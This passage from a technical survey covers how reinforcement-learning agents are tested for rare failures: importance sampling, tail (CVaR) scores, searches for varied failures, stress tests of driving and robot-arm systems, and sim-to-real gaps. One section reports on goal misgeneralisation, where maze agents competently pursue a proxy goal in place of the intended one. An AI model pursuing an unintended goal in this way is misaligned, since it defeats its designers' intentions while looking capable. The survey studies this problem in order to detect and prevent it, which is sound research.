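where Z is the average of √f(θ) over the ordinary level distribution. Estimating Z requires only the predictor, which is much cheaper to run than the agent.

This technique, called importance sampling, uses the weights to make the estimate unbiased. If the ordinary distribution produces level θ with probability μ(θ), the test runs it with probability μ(θ)√f(θ)/Z. Multiplying by the weight Z/√f(θ) leaves μ(θ), so the expected value of P̂ is the true failure probability however poor the predictions are, as long as f is above zero wherever the agent can fail.

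The square root minimises the variance when the predictions are correct. Let q(θ) be the probability of running level θ. The part of the variance that depends on q is Σ μ(θ)²(1 − p(θ))/q(θ), where 1 − p(θ) is the agent's failure rate. This sum is smallest when q(θ) is proportional to μ(θ)√(1 − p(θ)). A level that the agent fails 1% of the time should therefore be run a tenth as often, relative to its ordinary frequency μ(θ), as one that it always fails.

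Uesato and colleagues used a simpler rule to find a single failure. They drew 1,000 candidate levels for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran the agent on the level with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. In the driving task, the agent steered a simulated car round random tracks and failed if it hit a wall.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
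| To find a failure, random levels | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure probability, random levels | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure probability, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time. Random testing of the humanoid needs more episodes than training, which took fewer than 300,000.

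Guidance reduces the work needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of about 3,000, but reduces the work needed to estimate the failure probability by a factor of only 34. Estimation benefits less because it has to cover every type of failure that contributes much to the total probability, while a search can stop at the first failure, however unusual.

Rerunning the levels the agent failed during training is an even simpler search, but it found no failures for one of the humanoid agents. An agent can learn to handle those levels and still fail on others like them.

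The estimates also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 had no failures by the end of random testing, so the test couldn't rank them. The version chosen using guided sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing. The final version wasn't the best choice, because reliability rose and fell even late in training.

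### When the predictor misses a type of failure

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in nearly every test. Suppose an agent always fails on two rare types of level, A and B, each 0.01% of the distribution, and completes all others, so its true failure probability is 0.02%. The predictor correctly rates type A as risky but rates type B as safer than an ordinary level.

| Level type | Share of the distribution | Chance of acceptance | Expected number in 10,000 episodes | Weight of a failure |
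|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 1 | 99 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| All others | 99.98% | 0.01 | 9,901 | – |

About 90% of tests contain no type B level and give an estimate near 0.01%, half the true value, with a standard error of only about 0.001 percentage points. The remaining tests usually contain one, and its large weight raises the estimate to about 0.11%, more than five times the true value. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but an evaluator runs only one and will probably get the low estimate, which looks precise because its standard error is small.

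*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage. It warns that an estimate can collapse even when the new sampling scheme produces many more rare events.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor had good coverage, because missing an important type of failure would have made the estimates vary widely. They could check this by repeating the estimate many times and comparing it with millions of random episodes, but an evaluator in practice would have neither the repeated estimates nor the random episodes. Training the predictor on weaker agents helps, since it tends to make the predictor overestimate risk. For the humanoid, they also used a network that predicts higher risk for levels unlike those in its training data. But if the finished agent has a weakness that weaker agents didn't share, the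 predictor's training data contains no examples of it.

Drawing half of the test levels from the ordinary distribution provides some protection, because every level then appears at least half as often as it would in a random test, and no weight can exceed 2. In the example, more than half of the tests would still miss type B, but a single failure of that type would raise the estimate to about 0.03% instead of 0.11%. Limited weights also make it easier to prove error bounds. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator whose guarantees hold for a finite number of weighted samples.

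To estimate CVaR from the same weights, the evaluator sorts the levels from lowest to highest success rate and adds up their weights, each divided by n, until the total reaches α. In the example without type B, the 99 failing levels together represent 0.01% of the distribution. The CVaR at 0.01% would therefore use about 99 levels, compared with one in a random test of the same size.

### Searching for varied failures

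A search that only maximises failure may find the same weakness repeatedly. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* that a test should look for varied faults instead of as many as possible. They use quality-diversity search, which keeps a collection of good solutions that differ in specified ways.

The best-known version, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into a grid, for example by how far the agent travels and how often it turns. It changes a stored level at random, runs the agent, and finds the grid cell that matches the agent's behaviour. It stores the new level in that cell if the cell is empty or the new level scores better than the one already there. Mazouni and colleagues give a level a better score when the agent's return is lower, so each cell ends up with the level that produced the lowest return found for one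 kind of behaviour.

*Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of search to a maze agent trained with ACCEL. The method, DSAGE, looks for solvable mazes that cover as many combinations of wall count and the agent's average path length as possible. A failed run counts as the longest possible path. To save simulation time, DSAGE uses a neural network to predict which tiles the agent will visit and how long its path will be. It searches with these predictions, runs the real agent on a selection of the resulting mazes, and retrains the network on the outcomes.

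One of the mazes it found has very few walls, yet the agent gets stuck in the top half and never reaches the goal in time. The same agent completes a cluttered maze with several dead ends.

DSAGE needed about 34,000 maze evaluations to reach the coverage and quality that MAP-Elites reached with 100,000. At 50 episodes per maze, that is still 1.7 million episodes, 17 times as many as the ranking stage of Rutherford and colleagues' CVaR test. Many of these episodes are in mazes that the agent completes, because Bhatt and colleagues wanted to map its behaviour in general.

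### Trucks and robot arms

Adaptive stress testing (AST) trains a second reinforcement-learning agent, the adversary, to cause failures by disturbing the system under test. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies AST to a commercial truck's driving software in a simulator. As another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Each complete sequence of errors corresponds to a level.

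At each step, the adversary's reward is the log-probability of the error it adds, so errors that are more likely under the sensor model earn a higher reward. If an episode ends without a collision, the adversary receives a penalty that is larger the further the truck stayed from the other vehicle. This distance gives the adversary a signal to learn from before it has caused any collisions.

Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. After 1,000 training episodes, AST caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 test episodes. Most of these collisions followed a similar pattern, a common problem called mode collapse. Warner and colleagues also tested diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the 30% of error sequences that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 episodes, but they were more varied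 and involved much more probable errors.

By the 3/n rule, the 2,000 random episodes put the truck's collision rate under this sensor model below about 0.15%. The 94.6% is not an estimate of that rate. Warner and colleagues chose the model as an upper limit on sensor error, so the collision rate with real sensors that meet this limit should be no higher.

Failure counts can also mislead when they include duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examines 52 published test scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects irrelevant to the car's decisions. The paper also criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes.

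Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a series of more common ones. For example, an evaluator can find the tenth of scenarios that bring a car closest to a collision, generate more scenarios like these, take the closest tenth of those, and repeat. If collisions begin after four steps, their probability is about 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners already use similar techniques to test driving systems, but have difficulty when scenarios have many adjustable parameters.

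The method needs a graded measure of danger, such as distance to the nearest vehicle. Uesato and colleagues ruled it out for their tasks because they recorded only whether the agent failed. It would also work poorly on the key mazes if the agent easily completed every maze that didn't need the key, because the results wouldn't show which of those mazes were closer to needing the key.

#### Robots that follow instructions

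Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and written instructions. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for settings where three such models fail at picking up and placing objects. Their method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours. It favours settings that produce different internal activations in the model, on the assumption that these will expose different weaknesses.

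They compared Q-DEG with random changes close to the default settings and with a search that only maximised failure. They gave each method 3,200 episodes, four per setting, and kept the settings where the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. The table gives success rates (%) in new episodes on a held-out fifth of those settings.

| Test settings | π₀-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π₀.₅ |
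|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 96.8 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Found by random changes | 29.2 | 56.3 | 77.4 |
| Found by maximising failure | 27.9 | 45.8 | 55.0 |
| Found by Q-DEG | 54.8 | 47.2 | 38.0 |

All three models are nearly perfect on the default tasks and much worse elsewhere. Each column uses settings found for that model, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The second row leaves out settings where the model succeeded or failed all four times, so even that row doesn't measure success on typical random changes.

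Zhao and colleagues then trained each model further on its own successes in the settings Q-DEG had found. The results showed that fixing the failures found by one search can leave most of those found by another. For π₀.₅, success rose from 38.0% to 81.8% on held-out Q-DEG settings, but only from 55.0% to 58.0% on settings found by maximising failure.

Variety alone may not make a search more efficient. In *FATE-VLA* (2026), the failure rate of a search that only spread its tests widely differed from that of random testing by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points on every model that wasn't already at the ceiling. Searches guided by a learned model of failure did better. However, using a single decision tree as that model could concentrate the search on a narrow range of behaviour, while a random forest, which combines many trees, kept it broader.

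Searches can also change the objects themselves. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for small shape changes that make robots fail at grasping, insertion or moving jointed objects. One of its main measures is how much the success rate drops from the original object to the worst shape found. This shows how severe a weakness is, but not how often a robot would encounter such a shape.

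### Impossible levels in a search

A search for failures selects for impossible levels, whereas a random sample contains them only as often as the generator produces them. In the example where the agent fails only on type A, suppose that a further 0.3% of levels are impossible and the predictor accepts them all. These levels would make up about 23% of the test episodes and 30 of every 31 failures. A search therefore needs to apply a solvability filter to each candidate before counting a failure.

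Solvability is easy to check in a maze, and DSAGE includes this check in its objective, which is 1 for a solvable maze and 0 otherwise. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from successful episodes of a separately trained agent, leaving out the first ten seconds of each, so at least one agent had stayed standing from every pose in the test.

Robot-arm tasks have no comparable check. Q-DEG moves objects back if a change contradicts the instruction, such as when a bowl described as "next to" a plate is now far from it, but this doesn't guarantee that the robot can complete the task. Q-DEG therefore gives a score of zero to any setting where the model fails all four episodes, much like the rule that Mead and colleagues use in training. Q-DEG's rule has a 66% chance of excluding a solvable setting where the model succeeds 10% of the time, and it always excludes one where the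 model never succeeds.

The drawback of this rule is clearest in a further test, which drew all 25 numbers uniformly from their full ranges. π₀-FAST failed consistently in the 800 settings tested, so it had no mixed results. The test can't show how many of these settings were impossible.

Mead and colleagues had the same difficulty in Sokoban, where most random levels are impossible because a single unreachable crate or target makes a level unsolvable. Four of the 20 human-designed test puzzles were not completed by any of their methods. These puzzles are presumably solvable, but a filter that kept only levels solved by at least one of the trained agents would reject them.

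For the truck, Warner and colleagues classed a collision as unavoidable if avoiding it would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which is more than the truck can manage. By this test, four of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling were unavoidable and five were failures of the driving software. But a truck that reacts too late will also need to brake harder than it can. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so an earlier reaction might have prevented some of the four. Testing solvability would require checking whether any driver could have avoided the collision from the start of the episode.

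Some search methods can find failures that were certainly avoidable. Mazouni and colleagues describe one by Eniser and colleagues, which takes a problem the agent has solved and makes it easier, for example by removing a wall from a maze. The agent's earlier route is still open, so the new maze must be solvable, and if the agent now always fails, its policy is at fault.

### From a failure to its frequency

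A repeatable failure on a solvable level proves that the agent has a weakness, whichever method found it. The number of failures a search finds depends on the agent, but also on the search's budget, its starting points and how it counts near-duplicates. If a search finds twice as many failures in one agent as in another, the first agent may still fail less often on random levels. A search that finds no failures doesn't provide a bound like 3/n on the failure rate, because its levels are not a random sample.

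Importance weights can turn a search's results into an estimate only if the evaluator knows how much more likely the search made each level. Uesato and colleagues designed their sampler so that these ratios are known. MAP-Elites and DSAGE build each level from earlier results, so there is no simple way to calculate its weight.

Once a search has revealed a type of environment where the agent fails, an evaluator can often measure separately how common that type is. For the key mazes, a path search can treat the locked door as a wall. A maze requires the key if this search finds no route to the goal, but there is a route to the key and then through the door to the goal. The evaluator can check a million random mazes this way without running the agent. If 100 of them require the key, such mazes make up about 0.01% of the distribution.

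Running the agent on those 100 mazes then gives an unbiased estimate of its success rate on the type, because they are a random sample of it. The mazes that the search found are not a random sample, since the search may have picked the hardest ones. If the agent fails on all 100, this weakness adds about 0.01 percentage points to its overall failure rate. At ten episodes per maze, the measurement takes 1,000 episodes. A random test would have to run the agent on a million levels to include as many mazes of this type.

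## What a tail score says about unfamiliar hard settings

An agent with a high CVaR succeeds on the sampled levels that are hardest for it. Anyone deploying the agent needs to know whether it will also succeed under hard conditions in actual use. A high score is evidence of this under some changes in conditions but not others.

### Changes in frequency and new kinds of level

CVaR at α is a lower bound on the mean success rate if some tested levels become up to 1/α times as common. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) uses a similar measure in supervised learning. The measure estimates a model's performance on the worst subpopulation of its data, so that developers can choose a robust model before deployment.

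A subpopulation contains only cases from the population, so CVaR does not limit how badly the agent does in use on levels that the generator cannot produce. Those levels have probability zero in the test, and multiplying zero by any finite factor 1/α still gives zero.

Gilewicz and colleagues report that agents trained with ACCEL-grow for the W01-TEK robot have a CVaR at 25% of 91.2% on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty. If some of these terrains became up to four times as common, the agents should still succeed about 91% of the time. The same agents succeeded 59.0% of the time on a separate set of terrains that no method trained on. The two figures are compatible because nearly all of the separate terrains have larger obstacles than any in the random test.

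### Held-out terrain

The held-out set has seven families of terrain at four strengths each, with 64 levels per strength. The table compares its obstacles with those on random levels, before they are scaled to each robot's size.

| Family | Strengths in the held-out set | Largest at quarter difficulty | Largest at full difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward stairs | 2, 4, 6, 8 cm | 1.25 cm | 5 cm |
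| Downward stairs | 2, 4, 6, 8 cm | 2 cm | 8 cm |
| Uphill slopes | 5, 10, 15, 20° | 4.5° | 18° |
| Downhill slopes | 5, 10, 15, 20° | 5° | 20° |
| Trenches (width) | 5, 10, 15, 20 cm | 1.5 cm | 6 cm |
| Waves (compared with random bumps) | ±2, 4, 6, 8 cm | ±2.5 cm | ±10 cm |
| Blocks | ±2, 4, 6, 8 cm | ±1.5 cm | ±6 cm |

Of the 28 combinations, 25 exceed the largest matching obstacle in the quarter-difficulty test, and seven exceed anything the training generator can produce. The rest are still unusual because each has only one kind of obstacle, while a random level mixes several.

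On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method that led on random levels did not lead on held-out terrain. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Robot | Method | Random levels, mean | Random levels, CVaR at 25% | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP | 64.0 | 63.7 | 40.4 |
| Go1 | Terrain-CL | 62.3 | 60.9 | 45.8 |
| Go1 | DR-easy | 61.6 | 60.4 | 38.6 |
| Go2 | Terrain-CL | 34.1 | 28.9 | 27.7 |
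| Go2 | ACCEL | 27.8 | 21.5 | 33.4 |
| Barkour | Terrain-CL | 60.1 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
| Barkour | ACCEL-LP | 59.0 | 49.2 | 30.1 |
| Barkour | SFL | 31.1 | 19.4 | 45.2 |

On all three robots, the method with the best mean score also has the best CVaR, so selecting by CVaR would not have changed the choice. The mismatch between CVaR and held-out performance is largest for SFL on Barkour, which has less than half of Terrain-CL's CVaR but the best score on held-out terrain.

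Some of the changes in the top-ranked method involve small margins. ACCEL-LP leads Terrain-CL by 1.7 points on Go1's random levels, and SFL leads Terrain-CL by 2.4 points on Barkour's held-out terrain. Neither lead is statistically significant, and Terrain-CL would have been a reasonable choice for both robots on either test.

The held-out gaps between methods that scored about the same on random levels are stronger evidence. On Go1, DR-easy and Terrain-CL are within a point of each other on random levels, by both mean and CVaR, but 7.2 points apart on held-out terrain. On Barkour, ACCEL-LP and Terrain-CL are about a point apart in mean on random levels but 12.7 points apart on held-out terrain.

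Gilewicz and colleagues did not filter out unsolvable levels from the held-out set, so some failures may be unavoidable. They also chose its seven families by hand, and the leaders might have been different with more trenches and fewer stairs.

### Capability envelopes

Gilewicz and colleagues measured capability envelopes to find out which obstacles stop each agent. They took one feature, such as upward stairs, kept everything else flat, and increased the feature's size in six equal steps to the end of the generator's range, with 64 levels per step. The envelope is the largest size at which the agent succeeds at least half the time, or 0 if it doesn't do so at the smallest size.

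| Robot | Method | Uphill (°) | Downhill (°) | Stairs up (cm) | Stairs down (cm) | Gaps (cm) | Blocks (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | DR-easy | 16.5 | 20.0 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Go1 | Terrain-CL | 18.0 | 20.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Barkour | DR-easy | 13.8 | 11.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Barkour | Terrain-CL | 17.8 | 19.3 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Barkour | SFL | 18.0 | 18.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.0 |

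The envelopes may explain why DR-easy and Terrain-CL tie on Go1's random levels. Every obstacle in that test is smaller than both methods' limits, so both succeed almost as often as they do on flat ground. The held-out set includes upward stairs and blocks of 4 cm, which exceed DR-easy's limits but are about equal to Terrain-CL's.

On Barkour, SFL handles higher steps and blocks than the other two methods but fails more than half the time at gaps of only 1 cm. This weakness probably lowers its score on nearly every random level, but in the held-out set it matters only in the trenches.

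Envelopes also need careful reading. On Go1, PAIRED+BiBC has an envelope of 0 for every feature, although it completes 24.6% of random levels, because it succeeds only 38.7% of the time even on flat ground. With 13 of the 14 methods, by contrast, W01-TEK agents can handle the roughest ground, the steepest descents and the tallest downward steps that the generator offers, so their real limits are unknown. The test also raises only one feature at a time, so it leaves out combinations such as stairs on a slope.

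### Hard for one agent, easy for another

SFL on Barkour and ACCEL on Go2 both succeed more often on the held-out terrain than on the random levels, although the held-out obstacles are mostly much larger. Difficulty depends on the agent as well as the level.

It also depends on the robot. Even when the terrain is scaled to each robot's size, it is much easier for W01-TEK than for the other four. The methods rank in a broadly similar order on W01-TEK, Go1, Go2 and Barkour, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.86. A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Spot's rank correlations with the other robots range from −0.61 to −0.28, so methods that do well on the others tend to do worse on Spot.

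CVaR averages over the levels that are hard for the agent being tested, and these may not be the levels its users have in mind. For example, someone who plans to send a robot up stairs needs to know its success rate on stairs.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent may fail on an unfamiliar level because it lacks the necessary skill, or because it skilfully pursues a goal that its designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines when training produces agents of the second kind.

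In the main example, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top-left corner in most training levels, so an agent that simply goes to the corner earns almost as much reward as one that looks for cheese. Going to the corner is a proxy goal.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

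#### Why averages permit it and minimax regret does not

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 0.1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always heads for the corner is optimal on the other 99.9% and loses at most 1 on each of the rest, so its average return is within 0.001 of the maximum. Training that gets within 0.01 of the maximum could therefore end with this policy. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the policy may lose more than C on each.

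Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose training may end with an average return up to ε below the maximum. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, some policy within ε of the maximum pursues the proxy goal in deployment. Its average true return there falls short of the best possible by more than C times the share of distinguishing levels in deployment. The theorem shows only that training can end with such a policy.

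In this analysis, a policy that is near-optimal under minimax regret also has a near-optimal average return. The agents can see the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal on every level, and the lowest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, so its average return is within ε of the best possible, however often each level appears.

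This guarantee covers only levels in Θ, and regret stagnation can weaken it when the agent sees only part of a level.

#### What happened in training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of 13 × 13 maze.

- In *Cheese in the Corner*, the proxy goal is to reach the corner.
- In *Cheese on a Dish*, the proxy goal is to reach a dish that usually has the cheese on it.
- In *Keys and Chests*, the agent earns a reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels usually have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is nearly always useful. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, so it wastes time.

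The share of distinguishing levels in the training generator ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and the agents were tested on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. DR agents pursued the proxy goal when the share was below about 10% in *Cheese in the Corner* and *Keys and Chests*, and below about 1% in *Cheese on a Dish*.

Regret-based methods generally needed far fewer such levels. In *Cheese in the Corner*, PLR and ACCEL learned the true goal at a share of 1%. With exact regret, which a program calculated by solving each maze, ACCEL learned the true goal in all three environments at every share above zero.

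Estimated regret was less reliable. In *Keys and Chests*, ACCEL did worse than DR when it estimated regret by treating the best return so far on a level as the best achievable. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return there by luck, and the estimate understates the regret on those levels.

ACCEL's results also depended on its editing rules. In the main experiments, its edits could copy and vary distinguishing levels but not create them. In a further experiment, edits could move the cheese anywhere, and ACCEL learned the true goal even when the training generator produced no distinguishing levels.

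#### Whether a tail score would reveal it

Suppose an agent always completes levels with the cheese in the corner and always fails the others, and an evaluator draws solvable test levels from the training generator.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Mean success rate | CVaR at 1% | Expected number in 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 1 |
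| 0.001% | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the cheese was moved out of the corner in only 1% of levels, DR agents in *Cheese in the Corner* still pursued the proxy goal. Such an agent would have a nearly perfect mean score but a CVaR at 1% of 0. As the share of these levels falls below 1%, the CVaR at 1% also approaches 1. If the generator never moves the cheese, the agent scores perfectly no matter how many levels are tested.

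Even a CVaR of 0 doesn't show why an agent failed, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents in two other ways. The agents did well on non-distinguishing levels, so they could find their way through a maze. On distinguishing levels, the agents with a low true return had a high return for the proxy goal. An agent that couldn't navigate would have scored badly on both measures.

An evaluator can apply the same check to the levels in a tail, but only after guessing what the agent might be pursuing. Varying a single factor, as with capability envelopes, can suggest guesses. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze's walls and starting point fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. The resulting maps show that some agents had "blind spots", positions where they did not reliably collect the cheese.

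The two failures need different remedies. More practice at navigation would help an agent that gets lost, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it.

### What pass/fail scores leave out

A pass/fail score would also not reveal some wrong goals. In *Keys and Chests*, an agent that makes long detours for keys it doesn't need can still open every chest before time runs out, and would then pass.

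A walking robot succeeds by covering a required distance in any direction, so one that ignores its command and walks off to the side may pass. A robot that stumbles constantly but stays up also passes. One that crashes down a staircase gets the same score as one that stands still.

The severity of a failure can matter more than its frequency. Two delivery robots that fail on the same 1% of levels would have identical success rates and CVaRs, even if one fails by stopping short of the goal and the other by driving into a pedestrian.

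Evaluators can instead apply CVaR to a graded measure, such as the force of the worst collision on each level or the time and energy the agent used. Recording the smallest distance to an obstacle would also capture near misses. An agent that clears every obstacle by a centimetre in simulation has a perfect success rate, but slightly worse sensors or brakes could turn many of those near misses into collisions.

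### From simulation to physical robots

The CVaR results for navigation and walking all come from simulators. Gilewicz and colleagues also turned off random variation in the robots' physics during evaluation, so their tail covers difficult terrain but not unusually slippery ground or a heavier load. Adding friction and mass to each level's parameters would include those conditions.

Rutherford and colleagues argue that policies trained in JaxNav should work on real robots, because other researchers transferred a multi-robot navigation policy from a simulator of the same fidelity. They did not test this. They also note that JaxNav leaves about as much room between robot and obstacles as the test maps of the BARN Challenge, a yearly competition in navigating tight spaces.

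Teams in the BARN Challenge qualify in simulation and then compete with physical robots, which provides some evidence on whether simulated rankings carry over to the real world. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022) describes the qualifier. Teams developed their systems on 300 public obstacle fields, each 5 m square, and the organisers scored them on 50 unseen ones. The public fields range from nearly open ground to obstacles so dense that the robot has to squeeze through.

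*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024) reports that the team with the best simulation score in 2024 also won the physical final. But only the top four teams in simulation reached the final, so the result can't show whether a team with a low simulation score would have done well on a real robot.

The two aims can conflict, as they did for one team in the previous year's competition. In 2022, that team had been the only entrant to beat all the organisers' baseline methods in simulation. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2023) reports that the team's simulated score then fell because it had focused on closing the gap between simulation and reality. Ranking by simulated score would have penalised the team for that work.

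Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, note that legged-robot policies trained in simulation often perform worse on hardware because the simulator gets the physics slightly wrong. Their method adjusts the simulator until its joint readings and actions have the same distribution as the real robot's. With under five minutes of hardware data, it substantially reduced how far the real robots drifted off course. A pass/fail test based on distance walked might not have detected that drift. An evaluator could adjust the simulator in the same way before measuring a tail score.

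Robot-arm studies show that how closely simulated results match real ones depends on the simulator. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt two real tasks in simulation and compared three policies on each. Simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low, but the policies ranked in the same order as in reality on both tasks, which is modest evidence with only three policies. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), success rates in the existing simulator IsaacLab correlated with real ones at 0.65 for pushing a block and only 0.24 for routing a rope.

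These robot-arm comparisons use overall success rates, so they don't show whether a robot's worst simulated levels are also its worst real ones. The levels with the lowest simulated success may include too many that the simulator makes unrealistically hard, just as ranking by a few noisy episodes puts too many levels where the agent was unlucky in the tail. Levels that the simulator makes too easy would be missing from the tail. Researchers could test this directly by building some levels from the simulated tail and some from the middle of the distribution, then running the physical robot on both.

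### Where the tail is still better than the average

Averages have these limits too. Within the tested distribution, a tail score is more informative than the mean, which gives only a loose bound on how far success could fall if hard levels became more common. A tail score can also reveal a serious fault that barely affects the mean, as in the cheese-seeking example at a share of 1%.

The evidence is mixed on whether a lead in the tail carries over to unfamiliar levels. In Rutherford and colleagues' JaxNav experiments, average success rates on random levels were nearly tied, but SFL led in the tail, and that lead carried over to hand-designed levels. In their maze experiments, SFL's lead in the tail did not carry over.

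For the quadruped benchmark, the table shows how well three scores on random levels predict the order of the 14 methods on held-out terrain, using rank correlations calculated from the published means. It omits Spot, whose full-difficulty scores are nearly all close to zero.

| Robot | Mean, quarter difficulty | CVaR at 25%, quarter difficulty | Mean, full difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
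| Go1 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Go2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Barkour | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

At a quarter of full difficulty, CVaR predicts the held-out order slightly better than the mean on W01-TEK and about equally well on the other three robots. The mean at full difficulty predicts it better than either on Go1, Go2 and Barkour, even though no method completes more than 5% of the full-difficulty levels on Go2 or Barkour. The correlations are imprecise with only 14 methods, but the full-difficulty mean probably does better because those levels contain large obstacles like the ones in the held-out set, while even the hardest quarter of the easier levels contains only small ones. For a robot that will meet large obstacles, including them in the test seems to matter more than averaging over the worst of the small ones.
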